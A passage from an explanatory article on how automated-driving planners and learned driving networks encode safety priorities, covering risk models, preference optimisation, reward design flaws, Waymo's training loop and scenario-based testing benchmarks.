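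In the simulated crashes, harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The ethical planner therefore reduced its own estimate of risk to others, but the tests don't show that it would injure fewer of them. In February 2023, the team at the Technical University of Munich had only simulation results and was planning road tests, according to TUM (2023).

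### Risk from the other person's position

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A self-driving car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict exactly where both vehicles are going, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. The manoeuvre can therefore be low-risk from the car's point of view but high-risk from the driver's.

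Their own planner can minimise the car's own estimated risk, the risk estimated from other road users' positions, or the average of the two. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios, with three levels of uncertainty about how well other people could predict the car. Minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Minimising only other people's risk gave the highest total risk, because it put the car in so much danger.

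These percentages apply to different starting risks. If a passenger's risk is 2 in a million and a cyclist's is 12 in a million, an 8 percent increase adds 0.16 in a million to the passenger's risk, while a 15 percent reduction takes 1.8 in a million off the cyclist's. With numbers like these, the trade looks easy to justify to passengers.

The planner also adjusted to how well other drivers could predict its movements. In a merging example, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they could predict it well, but otherwise slowed and took a larger gap, much as a good human driver would. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated vehicles again did not react. A real car would have to estimate what a driver beside it has noticed, which is much harder.

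### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Everyday conflicts also involve the law, comfort and time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about how automated vehicles should handle them. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, and their expertise included motion planning, ethics, law and psychology. The reasons they gave in answer to open questions fell into 13 categories, including safety, compliance with rules, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local customs.

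The specialists then watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is visible. The researchers asked them what would happen next and why.

Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, including delay, discomfort and frustration among other drivers. Some also said what the car should do. Several thought it should overtake despite the line, and only one, a legal specialist, explicitly said it should stay behind.

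Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. The car should always put safety first. It should act pragmatically when strict obedience to the law harms other values, provided that it fully maintains safety. Otherwise, it should obey the law, with limited exceptions when a more important value requires them.

This order seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The sample was small and came mainly from the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. Several participants expected a human to take control and overtake, which nobody can do in a robotaxi. "Fully maintained" also needs a definition, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk, because crossing into the opposite lane always adds some risk.

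An opposite lane that looks empty may also be unsafe to enter. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s and the cyclist at 6 m/s. To pull out 10 metres behind the bicycle and return 10 metres ahead of it, the car must gain about 26.5 metres, including the lengths of both vehicles. That takes 4.4 seconds, during which the car travels 53 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed travels another 53, so the car needs at least 106 metres of clear road, plus a margin. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers can't see that far. The car should therefore treat the line as a warning of danger as well as a legal rule, and cross it only if its sensors cover the whole distance.

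But staying behind a cyclist for a kilometre adds about 83 seconds to the trip, and some participants noted that a car following closely can make the cyclist anxious. The car can reduce that anxiety by dropping back. A cyclist who falls may stop almost at once, so the calculation should allow no braking distance for the bicycle. With the earlier values, the RSS formula then gives a gap of 9.4 metres at 6 m/s.

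### The cost of too much caution

Excessive caution can also be dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars confuse human drivers and block traffic. Robotics researchers call the extreme case the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's software rates every movement as too risky and the robot stays still. A car that freezes in a junction may block an ambulance, or lead impatient drivers to pass it on the wrong side of the road.

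Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose an automated car at 12 m/s mistakes a plastic bag for a person and brakes at 6 m/s². A human driver is following 12 metres behind at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard. The automated car stops in 12 metres, leaving the other driver 24 metres to stop. That driver needs 30, and hits the automated car at 8.5 m/s (19 mph). Under RSS, the human driver would be at fault for following too closely, but people in both cars could be hurt. If the automated car had slowed at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind would have stopped in time.

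The risk formula gives a rough rule for when to brake hard. Suppose hitting a person would cause a harm of 0.5 and the rear-end crash would cause a total harm of 0.02. Hard braking then causes less expected harm if the object has more than a 4 percent chance of being a person, since 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. If nobody is close behind, the car can brake hard at a much lower probability. Slowing gently as soon as the object appears gives the sensors more time to identify it and any driver behind more time to react.

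## Teaching priorities to a learned driver

An engineer can write a braking threshold or a ranked rule directly into a conventional planner, but developers have to teach a learned driver the same priorities through training. After imitation learning, they usually refine the network with preference pairs, rewards or both. At any stage, a badly chosen example or reward value can teach the network priorities that nobody intended.

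### Copying human drivers

A common measure of the gap that imitation training minimises is the mean squared distance between the network's path and the human driver's:

L = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖²

Here pₜ is the human-driven car's position at time step t, p̂ₜ is the position the network planned, and T is the number of steps.

Deviations of the same size add the same loss in every direction. Suppose the human driver stops 2 metres short of someone on a crossing. A plan that ends 3 metres further back and one that ends 3 metres further forward each add 9 to the sum at the last step, but the second hits the pedestrian. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out this symmetry and also that small deviations can be dangerous. If the human passes an obstacle with 20 centimetres to spare, a path 30 centimetres closer hits it but adds only 0.09 per step.

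How quickly small errors compound depends on whether the car recovers from them. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake each time. If the car always recovers at once, a one-minute drive of 600 decisions contains 0.06 bad ones on average. If a mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings don't cover and it never recovers, all the later decisions are bad too. The expected number of bad decisions is then about εT²/2, where ε is the error rate and T is the number of decisions, which gives 0.0001 × 600²/2 = 18. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected number of bad decisions if the car always recovers, but roughly quadruples it if the car never does.

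The recordings contain too few recoveries. One remedy is to let the network drive in simulation, have a stronger planner or a human label what it should have done in the situations it reached, and then train the network on those labels. Yang and colleagues trace this idea to an older method called DAgger.

Crashes are even rarer in the data. In the test scenes of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real sensor recordings, the human drivers cause no collisions. A network that copies such drivers has no examples from which to learn how close is too close. Adding recordings of crashes would help only if someone labeled the crashes as the worse outcome, since imitation alone would teach the network to reproduce them.

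### Learning from pairs of trajectories

Preference pairs provide such labels. The usual way to train on them is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models. Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π_θ(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ] )

- y₊ is the preferred trajectory and y₋ is the rejected one.
- π_θ(y) is the probability that the network in training gives to trajectory y.
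- π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the network, made before this stage.
- Each log ratio is positive if training has made that trajectory more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
- β controls how far the network may move away from the frozen copy.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and −log makes the loss fall as the preferred trajectory gains on the rejected one.

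Suppose the swerve and the impact in the simplified scooter case each start with a probability of 0.10. Both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the swerve's probability to 0.20 and halves the impact's to 0.05, the bracketed term equals 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

The formula doesn't measure how much better the preferred trajectory is. A pair that contrasts a swerve with a fatal collision starts with the same loss, 0.69, as a pair that contrasts smooth braking with slightly rough braking. If a developer supplies 1,000 pairs about comfort and 10 about collisions, training will mostly teach comfort, even if everyone who labelled the pairs would put safety first. The developer can correct this by giving the collision pairs more weight.

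The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the swerve's probability falls to 0.08 and the impact's falls to 0.02, the loss is again 0.63, even though the swerve has become less likely. The lost probability has moved to trajectories that nobody compared. Shang and colleagues limit this kind of drift by penalising distance from the earlier network and by continuing to train on the previous stage's loss alongside DPO.

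### Building pairs from safety scores

The network in DriveDPO chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories, which a clustering algorithm extracted from human driving. It gives each one a probability and follows the most probable. Before the DPO stage, Shang and colleagues train it towards target probabilities that combine two measures. Their formula uses logarithms, but it amounts to

target probability ∝ (similarity to the human path)^0.1 × safety score

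The safety score is the NAVSIM score, which runs from 0 to 1. A trajectory scores zero if it leaves the drivable area or causes a collision that the test attributes to the automated vehicle, and its target is then zero however human it looks. The exponent of 0.1 makes similarity matter much less than safety. A thousandfold drop in similarity lowers the target about as much as halving the safety score.

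The direct preference optimization (DPO) stage samples 1,024 trajectories from the network's own output and selects a preferred and a rejected one. The preferred trajectory has the highest target probability. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the human's path among those with a safety score below 0.3. These pairs cover the cases that imitation handles worst, where a path close to the human's clips a car or a kerb.

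| Training | No at-fault collision (%) | Drivable area (%) | Progress (%) | NAVSIM score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Safety score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting the lowest-rated trajectory | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting a near-human trajectory | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
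| Human drivers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The second row shows a risk of training on a combined score. Training on the safety score alone produced more at-fault collisions than imitation did, but the overall result improved because the car left the road less often and made more progress. Shang and colleagues attribute the collisions to aggressive driving.

The best version still fails the collision test in about 1.5 percent of 12,000 four-second scenes, or roughly 180. A network that receives only its own car's state, with no cameras or lidar, passes the same test 93 percent of the time, so most of the scenes barely test whether a driver can avoid a collision. The other road users in NAVSIM also don't react to the car. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in which the car's actions change what happens next, DriveDPO completed 30.6 percent of routes on time and without a traffic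 violation, compared with 30.0 percent for an earlier system, TCP.

### A vision-language model as the judge

Safety scores leave out much of what people care about on the road, such as whether a car yields politely. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Waymo researchers, uses a vision-language model to choose between possible trajectories. The driving model first proposes 12 trajectories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives recent camera images, a top-down drawing of each trajectory, the car's speed and its route. Following the prompt, it considers the scene, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks, then picks one trajectory. Pairing that choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 preference pairs. The vision-language model is slow, but it only supplies training data, so the car doesn't need to run it.

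Xu and colleagues tested the result on 479 recorded situations. For each one, people had rated three trajectories from 0 to 10, and a plan gets its score from the rated trajectory it matches. The original model averaged 7.29. Training it to imitate the top-rated human trajectories raised this to 7.84, and adding VL-DPO raised it to 8.16, which is 4.07 percent above imitation alone and 11.94 percent above the original.

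Imitating better examples accounts for 0.55 of the 0.87 points gained in total. Without that step, VL-DPO scored only 7.44, and the average distance between its plans and the best-rated human path grew from 3.1 to 3.8 metres.

Pairs from the human ratings produced a score of 8.01, and pairs from the vision-language model worked better. Xu and colleagues suggest that 11 comparisons per scene provide more information than the three available from people. That is plausible, because the trajectories chosen by the vision-language model scored only 0.96 percent higher than the ones the driving model ranked most likely. A test with equal numbers of pairs would show whether quantity explains the result.

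The rating also doesn't measure safety. In one example, a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. The earlier models hold back, while the VL-DPO model drives on more efficiently, which Xu and colleagues present as better understanding. They may be right, but pedestrians sometimes turn back. A developer who trains for approval should check separately that near misses have not increased.

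### Takeovers as evidence

Test drivers also reveal preferences when they take control. TakeAD, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' survey, builds preference pairs from expert takeovers and from events where the system disengages. The natural way to build a pair is to label the human's trajectory as preferred and the system's plan as rejected. Takeovers are valuable data because they come from real roads and directly show the network's weaknesses.

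But a takeover doesn't show why the driver objected. One driver may take the wheel because the car is passing too close to a cyclist, and another because it has waited too long behind one. If both events become ordinary preference pairs, the second teaches the network to be less careful. The data also omit every mistake the driver didn't notice.

A developer can sort these cases by replaying the system's original plan in simulation. The pair belongs with the collision examples if the plan would have come dangerously close to someone, and should count for less if the plan would only have caused a delay. A driverless robotaxi produces no takeovers of this kind, since remote assistance advises the car without driving it.

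### When every crash scores zero

In reinforcement learning, the network tries out trajectories, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. Yang and colleagues write the aim as finding network settings θ that maximise

average R(τ) − λΩ(θ)

R(τ) is the reward for trajectory τ, and Ω(θ) can penalise the network for moving too far from its earlier self. Developers often use a benchmark score directly as the reward. The NAVSIM score is

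score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C)/12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, and C for comfort. Failing NC or DAC makes the whole score zero, while the other three form a weighted average. The formula therefore resembles a short ranked list with safety and road limits at the top.

The scooter case shows where this breaks down. The values below are illustrative.

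| Trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve into an empty lane | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Brake and hit the rider at 6 m/s | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going and hit the rider at 12 m/s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the other lane is empty, the swerve rightly earns a higher reward. If a lorry fills the lane, every trajectory scores zero, whether it ends in an impact at 6 m/s or one with four times the energy. Some reinforcement-learning methods compare each sampled trajectory with its group's average, so the network learns nothing from an example when the whole group scores zero. DriveDPO has the same problem, because none of its pairs ranks a trajectory that crashes gently above one that crashes hard.

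The obvious fix is to give crashes negative scores that get lower as severity increases. If the score were minus the square of the impact speed, divided by 144, braking would score −0.25 and continuing without braking would score −1. Both scores would still be below that of every trajectory that avoids a collision, but training would favor braking.

The score has weaknesses even when nobody crashes. A trajectory that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test gets (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58, the same as standing still safely, which gets (0 + 5 + 2)/12. When the only safe choice is to wait, a near miss earns the same reward as waiting. The formula also has no term for red lights or for staying on the correct side of the road. NC covers only at-fault collisions, so if the test always assigns fault to the driver behind, a car that causes a rear-end crash by braking for a plastic bag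 would hardly be penalised.

In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward but add up the logarithms of the collision score, the drivable-area score and the weighted average, together with a score for similarity to human driving. A near-zero collision score lowers the total so much that no amount of progress can compensate. They also train without pairs. They take the quarter of trajectories closest to the human's and label each one desirable if its reward is above one threshold and undesirable if it is below another, so more of the trajectories contribute to training.

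Their safeguard is weaker on the road than it looks, because the car has to predict its collision score, and the prediction can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose one trajectory has a predicted collision score of 0.99 and a weighted average of 0.80, while another has 0.90 and 0.95. If the logarithms have equal weights and the other scores are the same, the planner in effect compares 0.79 with 0.86 and chooses the second. If the collision scores are accurate probabilities of avoiding a collision, that trajectory is ten times as likely to cause one. Weighting the collision term five times as heavily reverses the choice, but a larger gain in progress could reverse it again. A minimum acceptable collision score would restore the safeguard, because the planner would reject any trajectory below it regardless of the other scores.

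### What an arrival is worth

The reward in Li and Okhrin's ethics-aware training study illustrates another common design error. Their simulated car earns 25 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a cyclist or leaving the road. Smaller terms reward speed and progress and penalise jerky driving.

Suppose a car can wait forever and score 0, or complete its trip with a probability p of hitting a pedestrian on the way. On these final scores alone, setting off is better whenever

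25 × (1 − p) − 15 × p > 0

The reward function favours a trip over not arriving as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 62.5 percent. It also penalises driving onto an empty verge as heavily as hitting a cyclist, and more heavily than hitting another car. The penalty for a collision is the same at any impact speed.

Developers can catch such errors before training by calculating the break-even point for every pair of outcomes. For the car to avoid any risk above one in a million, the pedestrian penalty would have to be about 25 million points. A penalty that large makes learning unstable, because the network almost never encounters it and has to adjust enormously when it does.

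Li and Okhrin avoid relying on the reward by giving risk its own limit:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here π is the driving policy, J its expected total reward, D its expected total risk cost and η the limit. The risk cost uses the Munich planner's formulas for total risk, equality and the worst-off, so, unlike the reward, it distinguishes a slow impact from a fast one.

Training enforces the limit through an adjustable weight, λ, in the expression J(π) − λ(D(π) − η). When the risk, D(π), is above the limit, η, λ rises and penalizes risk more heavily. When the risk is below the limit, λ falls. The expression resembles a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the acceptable risk and lets training find the weight.

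The risk cost is close to zero at most moments, so the network could easily fail to learn from the few dangerous ones. Li and Okhrin therefore replay an experience more often when the network's prediction of its reward or cost was badly wrong. Without this prioritization, the policy failed to meet the limit.

They trained on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data and tested on 75 others. The risk figures are on the study's own scale.

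| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk to everyone as a fixed penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Separate limit of 0.6, counting only the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Separate limit of 0.6, counting everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

In one scenario, a cyclist rides ahead on a narrow road with dense oncoming traffic. The car trained to limit everyone's risk stays behind the cyclist, while the car trained on reward alone tries to overtake and leaves the cyclist very little room.

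Moving risk out of the reward seems to help, and protecting other people appears to protect the car as well. The second finding is less certain, because results varied widely between scenarios. For the two versions with a limit, the standard deviation of the risk to others was 0.07, more than twice the difference between them. The study also uses the same risk formula for training and for measuring success, so an error in it would affect both. During training, it calculated the risk cost from the recorded future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added.

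The limit applies to average risk over a drive, so a mostly calm drive can stay within it despite one very dangerous moment. A maximum acceptable risk at each moment, like the one in the Munich planner, would prevent this.

### Waymo's training loop

Waymo combines several of these methods in a system with three parts. The Driver plans the car's movements, the Simulator generates traffic situations and the Critic evaluates the driving. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties. In the outer loop, Waymo retrains the Driver on corrected driving logs, as described earlier. The Simulator then tests the new Driver, and the Critic checks whether the problem has been fixed. Waymo releases the update only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

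All three parts come from the same foundation model, so they may share its errors, as may the onboard validation layer. If that model underestimates how suddenly children run into the road, the Simulator may rarely generate such a child, and the Critic may not flag a car that passes too fast. The Driver would then do well in every test. Records of real driving can expose the error, provided the Critic is not the only check on them. Waymo's explicit records of objects and roads reduce the danger because they make it possible to check measurable quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian.

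Waymo's training data once came mainly from manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. The driverless miles supply many more examples of rare events. They also mean that the software increasingly learns from its own past choices, so a flaw in its driving that the Critic does not flag could persist from one version to the next.

The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate the large "teachers." Waymo says the students retain the teachers' superior performance. Rare emergencies contribute little to the average loss in this training, so it would still be wise to repeat every collision test on the student, which is the model that drives the car. Waymo's account doesn't include the reward, so outsiders cannot calculate its break-even points or see how the Critic ranks a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's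 time.

### How far people agree with a ranking

Preference training assumes that human judgement is a good standard. The Reasonable Crowd dataset offers a way to examine this assumption. It contains 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories, and records which trajectory people preferred in each pair. Chang and colleagues used it to test the baseline ranking of ScenicRules.

The ranking matched people's preference in 80.9 percent of trajectory pairs. Adjusting the rulebook's thresholds, such as the minimum clearance, raised this to 81.8 percent. A random forest, a statistical model trained directly on the preferences, did slightly better at 82.3 percent, but people can't read its priorities as they can a ranking's. Individual annotators typically agreed with the overall preference about 84 percent of the time, so 100 percent isn't a realistic target for a ranking.

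Similar agreement percentages can result from very different mistakes. Annotators probably disagree most over pairs where either trajectory would be acceptable. A ranking could match them on all of these and still choose wrongly in the few pairs where one trajectory hits somebody. Reporting agreement separately for pairs that involve a collision would be more informative.

The test also leaves out progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset. Chang and colleagues argue that including them would not have lowered the result, since they rank last and would only break ties. But this assumes the ranking that needs testing. The 80.9 percent result shows roughly how people rank different kinds of safety and road discipline, but not how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in danger, a trade-off that cars face constantly.

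People's priorities seem to depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues kept safety-critical rules at the top and searched for the best order of the other four groups in each scenario. Agreement rose to 85.08 percent when they swapped only neighbouring groups and to 85.97 percent when they allowed any swap. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because picking the best of 24 possible orders for each scenario would improve the match even if people had answered partly at random. They appear to have tuned the orders and measured agreement on the same answers, so a fair test would need new ones.

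One tuned scenario also raises an ethical problem. Several pedestrians come close to the car, and the baseline ranking places a lane change above keeping course because it gives them more room. Most annotators wanted the car to keep its course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. They may have been right, since an abrupt lane change is also dangerous. But if the network learns to give people less room when they are to blame for coming too close, it could do the same to a child. Human preferences are a good guide for choosing among trajectories that already meet a safety limit, but they should not set that limit.

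### Whose driving style?

Some developers want the car to learn one person's preferences instead of a crowd's. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people driving through 20 simulated scenarios, including overtaking, merging and pedestrian crossings. Their network learns a numerical summary of each driver's profile and habits, and one stage of training rewards it for acting as that driver would. This reward contains no safety term, so someone who habitually follows too closely would get a car that does the same, unless another part of the training prevents it.

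The passenger can also give instructions such as "I'm late for work". For these, the network trains on a different reward:

R = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

Efficiency measures how close the car is to the preferred speed. Safety is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A large language model proposes the weights and the threshold based on the instruction and the traffic situation. An aggressive style raises both the efficiency weight and the preferred speed.

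Suppose the car can either squeeze past a cyclist or wait. Squeezing past scores 0 for safety and 1 for efficiency, while waiting scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for efficiency. Comfort is the same for both, so the totals omit it. With illustrative weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for efficiency, waiting scores higher, 0.56 to 0.30. If "I'm late" changes the weights to 0.3 for safety and 0.6 for efficiency, squeezing past scores higher, 0.60 to 0.42.

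Changing the threshold has a similar effect. For a car approaching a stationary person at 12 m/s, a time to collision of 3 seconds means a distance of 36 metres. Cutting the threshold to 1.5 seconds reduces this to 18 metres, which leaves no margin because the stopping distance calculated earlier for that speed is also 18 metres.

Wang and colleagues report that their car adapted to different instructions on Bench2Drive while remaining safe. However, the design lets a passenger save time by putting other people, such as cyclists, at greater risk without their consent. Developers can prevent this by using the same safety weight and minimum threshold for every passenger. Instructions could still change the comfort settings, the pace within the speed limit and the choice of route. A nervous passenger could also raise the threshold, as long as no passenger could lower it below the shared minimum.

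## Building scenarios for training and testing

A driving network learns its priorities from the situations in its training, and testers can see those priorities only when two goals conflict. Ordinary journeys contain few such conflicts, so developers build scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations that a computer can simulate. The scenarios they choose affect what the car learns to protect and which of its mistakes people notice.

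### From a sentence to a single run

A scenario usually starts as a sentence, such as "a scooter rider in the bike lane falls in front of the car". An engineer then turns the vague parts into ranges. The car might travel at 6 to 14 m/s, and the rider might fall 5 to 30 metres ahead. For each run, the simulator picks one value from each range, such as the 12 m/s and 15 metres in the simplified scooter case.

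Chang and colleagues write the ranges in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. One of their programs sends the car straight through a four-way junction while another car drives along its lane at 7 to 10 m/s. The program also varies how hard the tested car brakes and how far from the nearest object it starts braking (10 to 20 metres).

The ranges determine how hard the test is. In the scooter example, suppose every speed and distance is equally likely, and the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The car fails to stop in time in about 35 percent of runs. If the rider falls 15 to 40 metres ahead instead, the figure drops to about 7 percent. The same car would look five times safer on the second test, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the ranges used.

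### Where scenarios come from

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet recordings | Real behaviour and real sensor data | Most emergencies, and places the fleet doesn't drive |
| Crash reports | Situations that really went wrong | Near misses, and often exact speeds and positions |
| Expert lists | Systematic coverage of known manoeuvres | Anything the experts didn't think of |
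| Generated worlds | Events too rare or dangerous to record | Proof that people and objects behave realistically |

Relying on recordings alone would take far too long. Raquel Urtasun, founder and chief executive of the self-driving truck company Waabi, estimates in *Simulator realism* (2025) that human drivers have a fatal accident about once every 100 million miles. A truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 1,000 would have to drive for at least a year, on average, to encounter one.

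Scenario lists written by experts have surprising gaps. Chang and colleagues' scenario generator combines road users, manoeuvres and relative positions in more than a million ways, with up to three road users around the car. But those road users can only be cars or pedestrians, and the pedestrians can only cross the street or walk along the pavement, so the generator can't produce a scooter rider falling out of a bike lane. The benchmark draws on crash reports for cases like that.

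### The 227 scenarios of ScenicRules

Nobody can simulate a million combinations properly, so Chang and colleagues looked for a small set of combinations that differ from one another as much as possible. They write each combination as a list. In their example, [3, A, 1, C, 2] means that the tested car turns right, a car ahead goes straight on, and a car in the faster lane turns left. The distance between two combinations is the number of entries that differ. If the car in the faster lane went straight on instead, the new combination would be at a distance of 1 from the original.

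Their algorithm repeatedly adds the combination that is furthest from everything it has already chosen. It picked 100 scenarios with two other vehicles and 100 with two vehicles and a pedestrian. It chose the second group from 3,232 feasible combinations of seven entries each. Every combination it left out differs from at least one chosen combination in at most two entries.

That covers manoeuvres well, but not necessarily danger. A pedestrian crossing the road instead of walking beside it changes one entry, as does a car turning left instead of right. A developer who cares most about pedestrians could count their entry several times, which would make the algorithm choose scenarios with more varied pedestrian behaviour.

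The remaining 27 scenarios are near-accidents from collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes. Chang and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph summary of each report and gave it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote a Scenic program in about 30 seconds. Most programs needed only small corrections. The errors that remain mainly concern complicated positions and behaviour, which matter a great deal in a near-accident, so a person still has to check each program against its report.

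The last step is falsification, a search for values that make the driver fail. The search tries 30 sets of values for each scenario, scoring each run against the ranked rules and using the result to choose the next set. It balances values that have already caused trouble against those it has not tried. Chang and colleagues tested the simple path-following agent described earlier and a network trained by reinforcement learning. At about 20 seconds a run, the 6,810 runs for each agent take about 38 hours if done one after another.

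| Scenarios | Agent | Average error value | Highest error value | Runs with a broken rule | Different combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Simple | 0.127 | 0.979 | 76.6% | 168 |
| Common, vehicles only | Trained | 0.134 | 0.995 | 96.9% | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Simple | 0.124 | 0.979 | 86.4% | 291 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Trained | 0.161 | 0.933 | 97.7% | 350 |
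| Near-accident, vehicles only | Simple | 0.470 | 0.999 | 99.3% | 144 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Trained | 0.252 | 0.979 | 96.5% | 100 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Simple | 0.265 | 0.658 | 98.0% | 32 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Trained | 0.105 | 0.657 | 92.7% | 40 |

Chang and colleagues scale the error value described earlier to run from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken).

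### A 99.3 percent failure rate is not a crash rate

A run counts as a failure if it breaks any rule, including those about comfort and staying in the middle of the lane. The table has no column for collisions. The error value is more informative, and it is sometimes lower when the failure rate is higher. The trained agent broke a rule in 92.7 percent of near-accidents with vulnerable road users, with an average error of 0.105. The simple agent failed less often in common scenarios without pedestrians, at 76.6 percent, but its average error was 0.127.

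The search also picks difficult values on purpose. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in 90 percent of runs where the person steps out within 10 metres, and in 1 percent of other runs. If 80 percent of the search's runs are these close cases, about 72 percent of all its runs end in a collision. If only one in 1,000 such encounters on the road is that close, the real collision rate is about 1.1 percent. To estimate a crash rate, a developer has to weight each result by how often the situation occurs on the road.

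A third problem is that a pass-or-fail result ignores the priorities among rules. In one ScenicRules scenario, the tested car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. In one run, the tested car fails to yield and hits the other car. In another, it swerves clear but leaves the drivable area and enters the wrong side of the road. Both runs count as failures, although the swerve is better under any ranking that puts avoiding collisions first. In the scooter case, even a perfect driver would fail, because every available path breaks some rule. A fairer test would compare the car's error value with the lowest value any path could have achieved in the same run.

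### Could the car have avoided it?

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) search only for collisions, then check whether the tested car could have avoided them. They simulate the tested car and two others on a wide, highway-like road in the driving simulator CARLA. For each ten-second step of a one-minute run, the other two cars each get a speed and one of eight positions around the tested car, so 12 pairs of numbers describe a whole scenario.

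A small language model, called the Student, generates ten scenarios at a time, and the simulator runs them. If collisions stop becoming more frequent or stop happening sooner before reaching a set target, a more capable model called the Teacher adds advice. It might suggest that one car cut in while the other blocks the escape route.

About 91 percent of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 79 percent for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm, and 64 percent for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback. However, PAFOT found more collisions per hour of simulated driving, 179 compared with 136. The Teacher's contribution is unclear. With the tested car at 60 mph, scenarios that followed its advice produced 77 percent of the collisions but made up 78 percent of the scenarios. The Student's unaided scenarios caused collisions slightly more often. This comparison is slightly biased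 against the Teacher, which steps in only when the search is going badly.

Ghazal and colleagues look at the last two seconds before each collision. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear road ahead was longer than the distance needed to brake at 6.5 m/s², plus 1.5 metres.

| Search method | Avoidable collisions, car at 60 mph | Avoidable collisions, car at 48 mph |
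|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |

The two-second window may explain part of the jump between the columns. At 60 mph the test requires 56.8 metres for braking, but the car covers only 53.6 metres in two seconds. If it drove at a steady speed into a stationary car, the test would classify the crash as unavoidable by braking, even if the stationary car had been in view for half a mile. At 48 mph the car needs 36.9 metres and covers 42.9, so the same crash would count as avoidable. The other cars in these runs were often moving, which makes the effect harder to estimate.

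The test also allows no reaction time, and clear road ahead is little use to a car that another vehicle hits from the side. Ghazal and colleagues say they chose the thresholds themselves and treat the result as weak evidence. The idea is still valuable because an avoidable collision shows a fault that a developer can correct. The test would work better if the clock started when the sensors could first have detected the danger.

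### Hazards added to real recordings

Simulated images can confuse a network trained on real ones. Researchers at the University of Limerick and the car-parts company Valeo avoid most of this problem in *ReactBench-AD* by adding hazards to real camera recordings (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026).

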